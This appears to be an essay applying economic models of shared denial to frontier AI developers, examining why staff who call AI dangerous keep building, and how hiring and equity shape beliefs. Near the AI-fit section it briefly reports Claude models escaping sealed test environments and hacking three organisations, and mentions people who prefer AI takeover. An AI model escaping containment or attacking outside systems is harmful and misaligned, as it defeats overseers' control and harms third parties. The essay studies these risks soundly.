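| Accept the news | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Deny the news | 2.5 | 5 | +2.5 |

Each developer therefore does best by copying the others, so both shared realism and shared denial are stable. Shared denial is much worse, leaving each developer with −19.1, even after counting the comfort it brings, compared with 0 when everyone accepts the news.

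Two stable outcomes are possible when

(1 − *q*)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the harm that others' denial does to a realist, which is 18 in the example. The left-hand side is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they know their good news may be false. It is 3 here, because they expect 7 instead of 10. People who don't suspect their own habit lose no hope this way, so for them the condition holds whenever θL is negative and they depend on others at all.

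Under this condition, realism and denial can both be stable, but only if *s* falls between two limits. When *m* is negligible, realism is stable if *s* is at most (*c* − δαθL)/θH, and denial is stable if *s* is at least (*c* − δαθL)/(αθL + *q*(θH − θL)). For the ten developers, these limits are 0.25 and 0.10. Everyone accepts the news when *s* is below 0.10, and everyone denies it when *s* is above 0.25. Between those values, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the others to do.

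The number of developers makes a large difference.

| Developers sharing the result equally | Realism is stable when *s* is | Denial is stable when *s* is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 2.05 | at least 2.93 |
| 3 | at most 0.72 | at least 0.35 |
| 10 | at most 0.25 | at least 0.10 |

A developer that bears only its own results (α = 1) stays realistic until *s* is about 2, because it would suffer the whole loss of 20 from its own mistake. With three developers, a weight of *s* = 0.2 is too low to produce denial. This supports the idea that a market with few leading companies is less prone to denial, but it offers little reassurance because nobody has measured *s* for a company. At *s* = 1, the weight in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, denial is the only stable outcome with either three or ten developers.

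A larger disaster does not reliably end denial. If the loss after bad news were 30 instead of 20, realism would be stable over a wider range, up to 0.35, but denial would still be stable from about 0.11. Ten developers already in denial at 0.2 would stay in denial. Bénabou finds that in groups with other costs and payoffs, worse news can even push realists into denial.

In the example, developers share each other's profits, which rivals do not usually do. But the limits are the same if each developer keeps its own gain of 10 when things go well and they share only the disaster.

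### Whose beliefs spread, and who gets a hearing

Bénabou shows that a person's realism in an organisation depends most on how the people who can do them the most harm deal with bad news. A manager who ignores a warning may cause the staff to lose their jobs, while an overoptimistic employee does the manager little harm. When this difference in harm is large enough, staff follow the manager in accepting or denying bad news. In the ten-developer example, suppose one chief executive's decision caused the entire loss of 18. An employee with the same payoffs as one of the developers would then face the numbers in the table above, with "the chief executive" in place of "the other nine".

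Even without being threatened, employees may believe in their leader's plan because they would otherwise dread what the leader is about to do.

Someone who reminds the group of the bad news may get a poor reception, which Bénabou calls the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. If the ten developers have already pushed ahead, the truth comes too late to help them. It would only turn an expected gain of 7 into an expected loss of 20, and each would lose 5.4 in comfort. If the dissenter speaks before they act, they would be far better off if they all listened. But a single developer that listens while the others carry on is 2.5 worse off than if it had ignored the warning. Anyone who expects the group to reject dissent can also deny the news more safely, because nobody is likely to make them face it again.

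Averaged over good and bad times, this habit of denial leaves each developer 2.45 worse off. It does some harm even when the news is good, because nobody can fully trust good news. A group thinking ahead would therefore want to protect dissenters, even though it would later prefer to silence them.

People can also pick up the habit of not looking from one another. In a second version of the model, people never forget news, but they can choose not to learn it, and they dislike living with the knowledge of a bad outcome. Suppose a person has an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing, and feels an expected loss twice as strongly as an expected gain. If they don't look and the outcome is bad, they will make a mistake that loses them 4.

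- If everyone else looks, looking gives the person 10 or 0 to think about, an average of 5. Not looking leaves them expecting 3, so they look.
- If the others do not look, and their mistakes cost the person 8 in the bad case, looking gives them 10 or −8 to think about. The loss counts double, so the average is −3. Not looking leaves them expecting −1, which counts as −2, so they prefer not to know.

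Other people's ignorance widens the gap between the good and bad outcomes and makes finding out more frightening. An AI company may therefore be less willing to test for a danger when its rivals do not, even if the test costs nothing and no regulator will see the result.

### Herding, conformity and competition

Other processes can also lead a whole group to press on and seem calm. In herding, each person has some private information and sensibly gives weight to what the others appear to know. A new employee at an AI company may notice that experienced colleagues are not worried and conclude that they have good reasons. This inference should weaken once everybody can see the evidence. In Bénabou's model, everyone sees the same evidence from the start, so publishing more of it need not help.

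People who conform under pressure hide their real opinions but still hold them, so we would expect them to act on those opinions when nobody is watching, for example when they invest their own money. People in shared denial believe in the project and would bet their savings on it.

In AI, contagious denial is most easily confused with competition. A developer under competitive pressure may push ahead even with an accurate view of the danger. Bénabou deliberately leaves this pressure out of his model, in which others' choices affect how much a person wants to believe the news but not how much that person gains by acting. A realist among the ten developers holds back even if the other nine do not, because pushing ahead would leave it 2.5 worse off whatever they did.

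In a real race the two would probably reinforce each other, because a developer that will push ahead anyway, as in Tan's model, loses nothing by denying the danger.

### Political fiascos and lost shuttles

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in the early 1970s. He compared American policy failures, including the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that close-knit groups under stress are prone to illusions of invulnerability, self-censorship and pressure on dissenters, among other symptoms.

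Later research has cast doubt on much of Janis's theory of groupthink. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews a re-analysis of ten historical cases by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. The re-analysis confirmed Janis's division of his cases into good and bad decisions and linked the bad ones to faults in how the groups were organised, but it found no support for the idea that close-knit groups were more at risk. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory, although people had applied it very widely. An experiment by Won-Woo Park in 2000 tested 23 of its predictions. According to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, the experiment supported two of them and found significant results in the opposite direction for seven.

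Bénabou's theory could be right even if Janis's is wrong, because Janis was thinking of people who feel close to one another, whereas Bénabou means people who stand to gain or lose together, whether or not they get on. For the same reason, Janis's cases lend little support to Bénabou's theory.

Clark McCauley re-examined those cases and, as Esser reports, split the missile crisis into two decisions, counting one as groupthink. In four of the resulting six groupthink decisions, the advisers had sincerely come to believe in the policy. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, some went along in public without being convinced, though from outside these groups looked much like the other four.

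The inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 show in more detail how one organisation, the American space agency NASA, handled technical warnings. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

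Bénabou draws on both inquiries for a catalogue of ways in which organisations deny bad news:

- **Looking away.** After a piece of foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, managers refused requests for images of the damage.
- **Reversing the burden of proof.** Engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it.
- **Moving the standard.** Each time foam or a damaged seal failed to cause a disaster, staff treated the flight as evidence that such damage was acceptable.
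- **Misusing a model.** Staff assessed the foam strike with a computer program designed for objects 400 times smaller.

An AI developer could likewise skip a test, demand proof of danger from people it had denied the means to test for it, and treat a series of harmless releases as evidence that its safeguards work.

Bénabou argues that NASA's managers must have believed their own estimates, since they had no large financial gain to expect and the possible loss was terrible. That is plausible but not certain, because they also had a launch schedule to keep. According to Feynman's figures, the engineers who worked for these managers put the risk a thousand times higher, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff take their beliefs from their leaders. Perhaps the engineers could not ignore the evidence, because they handled the parts. If so, AI researchers who work directly with a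 model may be less prone to denial than the theory suggests.

Hindsight is another problem. Esser describes a study of the *Challenger* record in which statements consistent with groupthink were twice as common as statements that contradicted it, and became relatively more common in the 24 hours before launch. We cannot tell how unusual this was without similar records from successful launches.

### Betting their own homes

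Evidence from the American housing bubble is a better test of whether beliefs were sincere. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined the personal real estate dealings of 400 mid-level managers who issued or invested in securities backed by home loans. If these managers had known that a crash was coming, they could have misled their customers, but they would probably have used that knowledge when buying their own homes. The study compared them with 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

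The managers showed little sign of selling before the crash. In 2005, close to the peak, those who owned homes bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 owners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age and for who already owned several homes, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers also did significantly worse on their property than both groups over the decade.

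This is good evidence against the view that people in the business knew what was coming and kept quiet, but weaker evidence of motivated belief. The managers had more to spend because their incomes had jumped during the boom, by an average of 37% among those who bought homes, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues also allow that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble. A draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), found that property lawyers did better on their own homes than the managers, which suggests that some people close to the market saw more of what was coming. The published version used other comparison groups.

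The study also does not show that the managers became optimistic because of one another. Managers at the firms that did worst in the crisis also did particularly badly on their own homes, which would fit with beliefs spreading within firms. But optimists may have chosen to work at the same firms, or the worst firms may have laid off more people who then had to sell their homes.

Bénabou also cites work by Christopher Foote and colleagues on analysts at the banks that issued these securities. The analysts calculated fairly accurately what would happen if house prices fell, but thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide. An AI company might likewise write a sound account of how a catastrophe could unfold and still treat it as too unlikely to affect this year's releases.

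### How well does AI fit?

According to Bénabou, the enterprises most at risk of shared denial use new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and the people in them cannot easily escape the consequences of each other's mistakes. Frontier AI fits this description very closely.

Staff at an AI company depend heavily on the few people who decide what to train and release. Many also have shares, reputations and specialised skills that would lose value if the company's main project proved too dangerous to continue. In Bénabou's analysis of markets, people who have invested more are more inclined to ignore bad news, because admitting it means admitting a larger loss. A company that has committed to years of spending on data centres is in this position. But a researcher whom rival companies would gladly hire can escape a commercial failure by leaving,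 whereas a catastrophe would reach them wherever they worked.

The ten-developer example applies most directly between companies, because each company's safety depends on what the others release and none can opt out of the shared risk. But there are only a few leading companies, and the table above suggests that this makes realism easier to sustain.

A state with no frontier developers faces the danger but can do little about it alone, so it loses almost nothing by denying the danger, and it has more to dread when other countries are reckless. A state that hosts developers has more power to reduce the risk but may also have more invested. Bénabou suggests that politicians and regulators come to believe in a boom once it has gone so far that its failure would cause large losses, because their reputations then depend on its success.

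The theory applies equally to groups that warn about AI. Evidence that the danger is small is bad news for an organisation that campaigns for a pause. If its leaders ignore that evidence, they put the whole staff's jobs and reputations at risk, which may make it easier for the staff to ignore it too. In a 2008 draft, Bénabou adds that the same process can produce collective fatalism, in which people ignore a disaster and resign themselves to doing nothing. People who agree that nobody can stop an AI race may be helping one another avoid the discomfort of trying to stop it.

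The theory fits AI less well because people discuss the danger openly. The groups Bénabou describes suppress bad news, whereas staff at AI companies have publicly criticised their employers' safety practices, and outside critics constantly repeat the warnings. The heads of leading developers have also issued warnings, which should make staff more realistic if they take their beliefs from their leaders. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was also a realistic response to bad news.

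The evidence on AI is also less clear than the signal in Bénabou's model, where all the actors see the same signal and know what it means. Experts honestly disagree about the evidence on AI, so a company's calm about the risks is weak evidence of denial.

Leaders who accept the danger in general may still overrate their own safeguards, but that is not quite the contagious kind of denial. A developer that trusts its own AI systems and thinks its rivals are reckless still has to fear their mistakes. To gain the comfort that denial brings in Bénabou's model, it would have to believe that its rivals' systems were safe too. Researchers could check for this by asking staff, in confidence, how dangerous they think other companies' systems are. If denial is spreading between companies, staff should worry less about their rivals' systems as those rivals take more risks.

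## Why do developers who call the danger real keep building?

Many people at frontier developers say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. This is the strongest objection to explaining their conduct by denial.

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of these companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems can do AI research, their abilities may grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research. Signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By September, roughly 1,400 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

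Blunter statements from people who stayed in the industry followed that month, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and personally estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said that the industry needed to slow down. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

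These statements rule out the simplest explanation, that the whole industry has convinced itself AI is safe, but they are weaker evidence about the average employee. According to a count quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind on the day the letter appeared. Signing did not require a high estimate of the danger either, because signers were requesting the option to slow down later. One signer at Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so some people who give that figure may not plan their lives around it.

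Even someone who firmly estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10% won't pay for safety unless they also believe that paying would help. A motive can bias that belief instead of the estimate. In the five-actor example, each actor would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and a payment of 10 removes a tenth of the risk. The table shows what the payment seems to be worth to an actor that doubts its effect.

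| Risk the actor believes in | Payment removes a tenth of the risk | Payment removes a hundredth | Payment removes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15% | 15 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 0 |

An actor that thinks its restraint has no effect has no self-interested reason to hold back, however high the risk, and no altruistic reason either, because it thinks restraint wouldn't help the other four. If the risk is 50% and restraint would really have removed a tenth of it, the actor saves 10 by not holding back but gives up protection worth 50 to itself and 200 to the others. It can do this while truthfully telling a newspaper that the risk is 50%.

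Partial doubt about the danger is a less reliable excuse for not paying. An actor that puts the risk at 15% will refuse to pay if it thinks the payment would remove less than about 7% of the danger, but at 50% it will refuse only if it thinks the payment would remove less than 2%. So an actor that becomes more worried must also become more fatalistic to keep refusing. Fatalism, like any belief about the danger, makes an actor a sincere free-rider only if the cost of paying helped produce the belief.

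### "Someone else will build it"

The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". An Anthropic employee wrote "We can't do this unless everyone does" in the signers' comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied from the letter's website.

For many developers, stopping alone would probably not delay the most advanced systems. Several companies can build frontier models, and if the one in fourth place stopped, its customers, chips and researchers would go to the three ahead of it.

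The claim that stopping would change little is harder for a leader to defend. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could delay the frontier by up to six months if it stopped. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, so six months would presumably reduce it somewhat. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Companies have offered some researchers packages of around $100 million because so few people can do the work, and those researchers have the least reason to think that a replacement would do it just as well.

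Rivals may also follow a developer that moves first. When Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). That is evidence that a developer can influence its rivals when the sacrifice is fairly small, but nobody has yet seen whether a rival would match a delay that required a large one.

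Believing that restraint is useless alone is very different from believing that it is useless even when everybody joins in. Suppose an actor puts the risk at 15% and thinks that its own restraint does nothing, but that restraint by five actors together would halve the danger. Under an agreement it would give up 10 and avoid 75 in expected losses, so it should strongly want one. The letter's signers ask for roughly this kind of agreement, and Amodei called early in 2026 for regulation to force industry leaders to slow down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). On this evidence, the signers are much easier to bring into a deal than a sincere free-rider who puts the risk at 1%.

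But developers give up little by asking for a future agreement. A government offer of a binding agreement would better test their reasons for building. Developers who keep building only because of competition should accept it. If developers instead find new objections, competition was probably not their main reason.

Another test is whether a developer applies the argument consistently. If others would build the same systems anyway, they would also deliver the same medical cures. A developer that takes credit for the cures but says the dangers would have come regardless is applying the argument only where it is convenient. Researchers could also ask people with and without a stake in building to forecast how quickly rivals would fill the gap if a company held back a model, then compare the forecasts and check them when a company does so.

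### "It is safer in our hands"

Coxon wrote in resignation posts that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly. Amodei describes the company's strategy more hopefully as a "race to the top", in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its precautions.

This belief makes restraint look harmful. Suppose a reckless rival will build a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe if one actor stays out of the race. If the actor takes part, it will win half the time with a system whose risk is 10%. The average risk then falls to 15%, which lowers the actor's expected loss by 50. Building looks like a contribution to safety, and the actor can say so while calling the danger serious.

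The argument fails if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry and so adds 5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. It is also weaker if the actor is overconfident about the safety of its own system. If that system really carries a risk of 18%, taking part lowers the average risk only to 19%, and haste that adds one percentage point cancels the benefit.

There is a serious case that Anthropic's strategy has worked. In his second essay on pacing, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

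Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He adds that it is also racing to superintelligence, which draws others into that race as well as the race to the top. Anthropic's safety record is also mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into three organisations. Amodei accepts that Anthropic had such incidents, though less severe than OpenAI's, and says every developer should act as if the worst one had happened to it.

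To judge the belief, outsiders would need to compare developers' safety without knowing which company they were grading, and estimate how much each company's presence has sped up the others. They could also ask a developer to state in advance what would convince it that a rival had become safer, and what it would do then. If all five actors were sure they were the safest, at least four would be wrong. But each could still be safer than the newcomer that would replace it, so widespread confidence does not prove that most of them are deceiving themselves.

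### "We will solve it in time"

A developer might think that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if nobody solves the alignment problem, and a 14 in 15 chance that somebody will solve it. It can then truthfully warn of a 15% danger while acting on its overall estimate of 1%, which is too low for it to join even a binding agreement.

Whether this applies to a particular person depends on what their figure means. Hubinger's estimate seems to be an overall one that already includes the chance of a solution, and he says that there is no plan yet, so he does not appear to be relying on one. Amodei is more confident, writing that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critique of an earlier Amodei essay, describes the strategy as relying on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute.

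Developers' confidence could be justified. Mowshowitz thinks the precautions are inadequate but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Customers dislike models that disobey them, so developers profit from some kinds of alignment research. Amodei also argues that researchers can learn far more about what can go wrong from current models than from those of 2023, and that if developers had slowed down then, nobody would have known how to use the extra time. That may well be right, but it is also a convenient justification for three years of building.

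Published forecasts would help outsiders tell a sound judgement from a convenient one. A developer could state which safety results it expects by which dates, and what it will postpone if they don't arrive. If it then moves its forecast of superintelligence from 2035 to 2029, and its forecast of a solution from 2034 to 2028, outsiders should ask what changed in safety research. There may be a good answer, since AI that speeds up capabilities research could also speed up safety research. If the developer has no good answer, its forecast of a solution is probably based on its release schedule.

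Amodei called for a slowdown after seeing progress accelerate from about the summer of 2026, which is some evidence of his sincerity. But his new position may require Anthropic to give up less than it seems to. The pacing he proposes does not mean halting training, and he writes that a coordinated version would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

### What researchers say off the record

Lawyers and colleagues review public statements, so private ones are valuable evidence. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at frontier developers for about an hour each, off the record, and described the results in June 2026 on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Almost all expected severe disruption to jobs. When Sun asked what a typical 17-year-old should do to prepare, most had no idea. Sun added that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to believe there was roughly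 a 10% chance of AI killing everybody.

When Sun then asked why they were building it, the most common answer was that success would bring enormous benefits, such as an end to disease. Many also thought that the path of technology was fixed, an attitude Sun summed up as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." A researcher who believed this could reason that they might at least make the product safer by taking part, and that they might as well secure a financial stake in the future.

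The interviews turned up the first two of the three beliefs examined here among people who accept that the danger is real. They also show how easily one belief leads to the next, and then to a well-paid job. But Sun did not choose people at random, since some were friends or acquaintances, and did not report how many held each view. Nobody else can check the conversations, and they took place before the July letter and the events of September. Above all, readers cannot tell from people's explanations of their own conduct whether the job led to the belief or the reverse.

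### Self-interest, duty and different values

Some people may keep building as ordinary free-riders, without any distorted belief. Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz. A researcher who thinks leaving would barely change the risk but greatly reduce their income needs no self-deception to stay.

Others may stay from a sense of duty. A safety researcher can believe that the company should slow down and also that leaving would abandon the people trying to make its models safe. A sense of duty to patients, or to a country facing authoritarian rivals, could also keep people building. This motive is easier to believe when acting on it requires a sacrifice, for example when someone moves from building more capable models to a lower-paid job in safety.

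People who agree about the size of the risk can also disagree about how much to give up to reduce it. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In the five-actor example, halving a risk of 15% is worth 75 to each actor. If halving it required a delay in medical progress that an actor counted as a loss of 100, that actor would refuse even with an accurate view of the danger. People exposed to the risk without their consent might still object.

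Sun also met a few influential people who did not much mind whether humans stayed in control, or who preferred that AI systems take over, but stressed that this was a minority view. If an actor counted human loss of control as a loss of only 50, instead of 1,000, removing a tenth of the risk would save it only 5 even if the catastrophe were certain. It would therefore not give up 10 to do so, whatever the evidence about the danger showed.

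People's values can shift to suit their interests too, as Konow's experiment on dividing money suggests. A developer might come to care more about the cures AI could bring because it is already building AI. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how they weigh those benefits against the risk before they have anything to gain from the answer, and again once they do.

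## Do hiring, pay and resignations change what an AI company believes?

An AI company's view of the danger can change without anyone in it changing their mind. People who think the work is too risky may turn down a job there or resign, and less worried people may take their places. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average belief caused by who joins and who leaves. Pay, colleagues and daily work can also change the beliefs of people who stay. Either process could leave the company with a low estimate of the risk, but only the second requires anyone to persuade themselves that the risk is low.

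### A company of a thousand people

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 800 put it at 5%, so the average estimate is 10%. Each year 30% of the worried employees leave, compared with 10% of the rest. The company replaces all 140 leavers, and 10% of the recruits are worried. After a year it has 154 worried employees (200 − 60 + 14), and the average estimate has fallen to about 8.9%.

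The decline stops when as many worried people arrive each year as leave. If *W* is the number of worried employees, the company has 100 + 0.2*W* vacancies a year, so this happens when

0.3*W* = 0.1 × (100 + 0.2*W*)

That gives about 36 worried employees and an average of about 5.9%. Changing the assumptions separates the effect of hiring from the effect of departures.

| Who leaves each year | Share of recruits who are worried | Average after a year | Average in the long run |
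|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the worried, 10% of the rest | 10% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% of everyone | 10% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 30% of the worried, 10% of the rest | 20% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| 30% of the worried, 10% of the rest | 60% | 10.6% | 13.3% |

A company can reverse the trend by recruiting people for their concern about safety. But worried people leave so much faster than their colleagues that they would have to fill about 43% of the vacancies just to hold the average at 10%.

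In the five-actor example, an actor pays for safety out of self-interest only if it puts the risk above 10%. A company that acted on its staff's average estimate would start at exactly 10% and fall below it within a year. If the worried employees left because the company spent too little on safety, the cost of safety helped produce the company's low estimate. The company would be a sincere free-rider even though every employee had weighed the evidence fairly.

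In real companies, a few leaders make the decisions, so one resignation from a senior team of ten may matter more than 60 among other employees. The average opinion of staff matters to the extent that leaders listen to employees, depend on them or are chosen from among them.

Rapid growth makes hiring more important than departures. If the company doubled its staff in a year, nobody left, and a tenth of the recruits were worried, the average would fall to 8.75%, slightly lower than after a year of lopsided resignations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". The beliefs of OpenAI's staff must therefore depend largely on whom the company has hired since 2023.

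Averages alone cannot show whether employees changed their minds or the company's staff changed. If nobody had left the company in the example, but 46 of the worried employees had lowered their estimates to 5%, the average after a year would have been the same 8.9%. To tell the difference, researchers would have to question the same people every year, including after they left.

Comparing new and long-serving employees gives a rough indication of whether worried people tend to leave. In the example, recruits start with an average estimate of 7.5%, and those still at the company five years later average 5.8%, because more of the worried ones have left. But Samuel Marks has observed that senior employees are generally more concerned. They may know more about unreleased models, and those at Anthropic may have joined when it was a small company founded by people who had left OpenAI. One insider's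 impression cannot settle the matter, but it is evidence against the idea that worried people are simply leaving.

Companies may also differ in whom they attract. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that staff at OpenAI, his previous employer, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understood the risks well. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). That reputation would attract worried recruits, as in the last row of the table.

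### What surveys can tell us

The best comparison of industry with universities comes from a University College London survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from the 99,516 people who had published AI papers and were invited to take the survey in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 who answered a question about which one thing about AI worried them most, about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 4% the problem of aligning or controlling AI, and 3% existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, reports that the share naming existential risk was much the same in universities and in industry.

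That similarity is weak evidence that working in industry makes no difference. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who put it at zero could both have answered "misuse". Also, only about 126 people named existential risk, and if they were spread evenly, fewer than 30 of them worked outside universities. A modest difference between the two groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

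Employers did seem to matter on other questions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% in universities) or job losses (9%, compared with 7%). Hardly any named environmental damage, compared with 2% in universities. Hiring, departures, the job itself or better knowledge of the technology could each explain why researchers in firms are more likely to think the public is too worried.

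Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, asked more directly about catastrophe. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these were the averages for three of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
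| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The industry column represents at most 18 people, so its small differences from the academics could easily be due to chance. The differences also don't all point the same way, since people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on the first two statements is much larger. Selection probably explains much of it, because people tend to enter safety research when they are already worried, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a single Cambridge fellowship.

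Field also had participants read a short article about AI, usually a warning about its dangers, and found that their opinions barely changed. Reading one article is a poor test of what years in a job do to someone's views. Still, if people's views are this stable, the views they hold when hired should matter a great deal.

Neither survey separates frontier developers from other companies, so "industry" includes machine-learning engineers at banks, who have little in common with people training frontier models. Response rates were also low. Fewer than 8% of the people University College London invited began its survey, and about 10% of those Field contacted took part. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

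### What the job does to those who stay

Survey evidence is scarce, so much of what outsiders know about how working at a frontier developer affects people comes from those who have done it. Leo Gao, who has worked on safety research at OpenAI, argued in 2026 that thinking about safety inside these companies is badly distorted. Gao wrote that researchers there have reasons to prefer work that also makes models more capable or improves the product, and little reason to think hard about how a method that works now might fail later. Gao also argued that they overrate what insiders know and come to feel that helping their company go faster and win is good, a habit that Gao considered especially bad at Anthropic.

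Gao's evidence was that typical employees often fail to foresee both rapid progress and alarming alignment failures. We would expect motivated optimism to make employees underestimate alignment failures. It is less clear why it would make them underestimate progress, since rapid progress would make their shares more valuable, although expecting slower progress does make the danger seem further away. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many outsiders also underestimate progress, and Gao gave no figures for either group.

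Several people who replied to Gao agreed, but one pointed out that the claim was bound to please the forum's readers, many of whom are critical of AI companies. This person added that employees could just as easily accuse the critics of distorted thinking, and neither side could prove it. Gao accepted that the critics' thinking is also distorted, in roughly the opposite direction, but thought they were much closer to the truth, and recommended spending time among both groups. Another participant distrusted looking for a middle position, because people can make themselves look moderate by choosing which extremes to stand between.

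One reply suggested that employees may call a released model well aligned because they compare it with unreleased models that behave much worse. This contrast effect would make staff sincerely less worried about their products than outsiders who had never seen the worse models, even if the staff had no wish to believe the products were safe.

Commercial pressure on research may also have grown. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he was "relatively well-insulated" from it, but that this would probably be different now. If researchers mostly study problems whose solutions also improve the product, they will mostly see problems that the company has good reason to solve. They could then become hopeful about alignment as a whole by reasoning fairly from an unrepresentative sample.

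Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, described these pressures before he was exposed to them. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He wrote at the time that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believed he was considerably more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. He expected the company to be something of an echo chamber and planned to keep in touch with people who held other views, but he would not promise that his views would never move closer to those of his new colleagues.

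That is a reasonable position, and it shows why testimony is so hard to interpret. If Carlsmith's estimate falls after several years at Anthropic, he may have learned something reassuring or absorbed his colleagues' opinions, and he may not know which. Outsiders can at least compare his later statements with the views he has published, and few employees have published theirs in such detail.

### Shares and salaries

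Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic, at least for now. He acknowledged that shareholders could lose a lot of money by deciding in favour of safety, and that this could bias their judgement or tempt them to act against the public interest. He weighed these risks against what he could give away, as well as security, freedom and his family's needs.

Critics replied that anyone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee answered that the value of their own shares had never noticeably affected their arguments inside the company for expensive precautions. Another person objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought friends, status and the fear of saying something wrong were much stronger sources of bias than shares.

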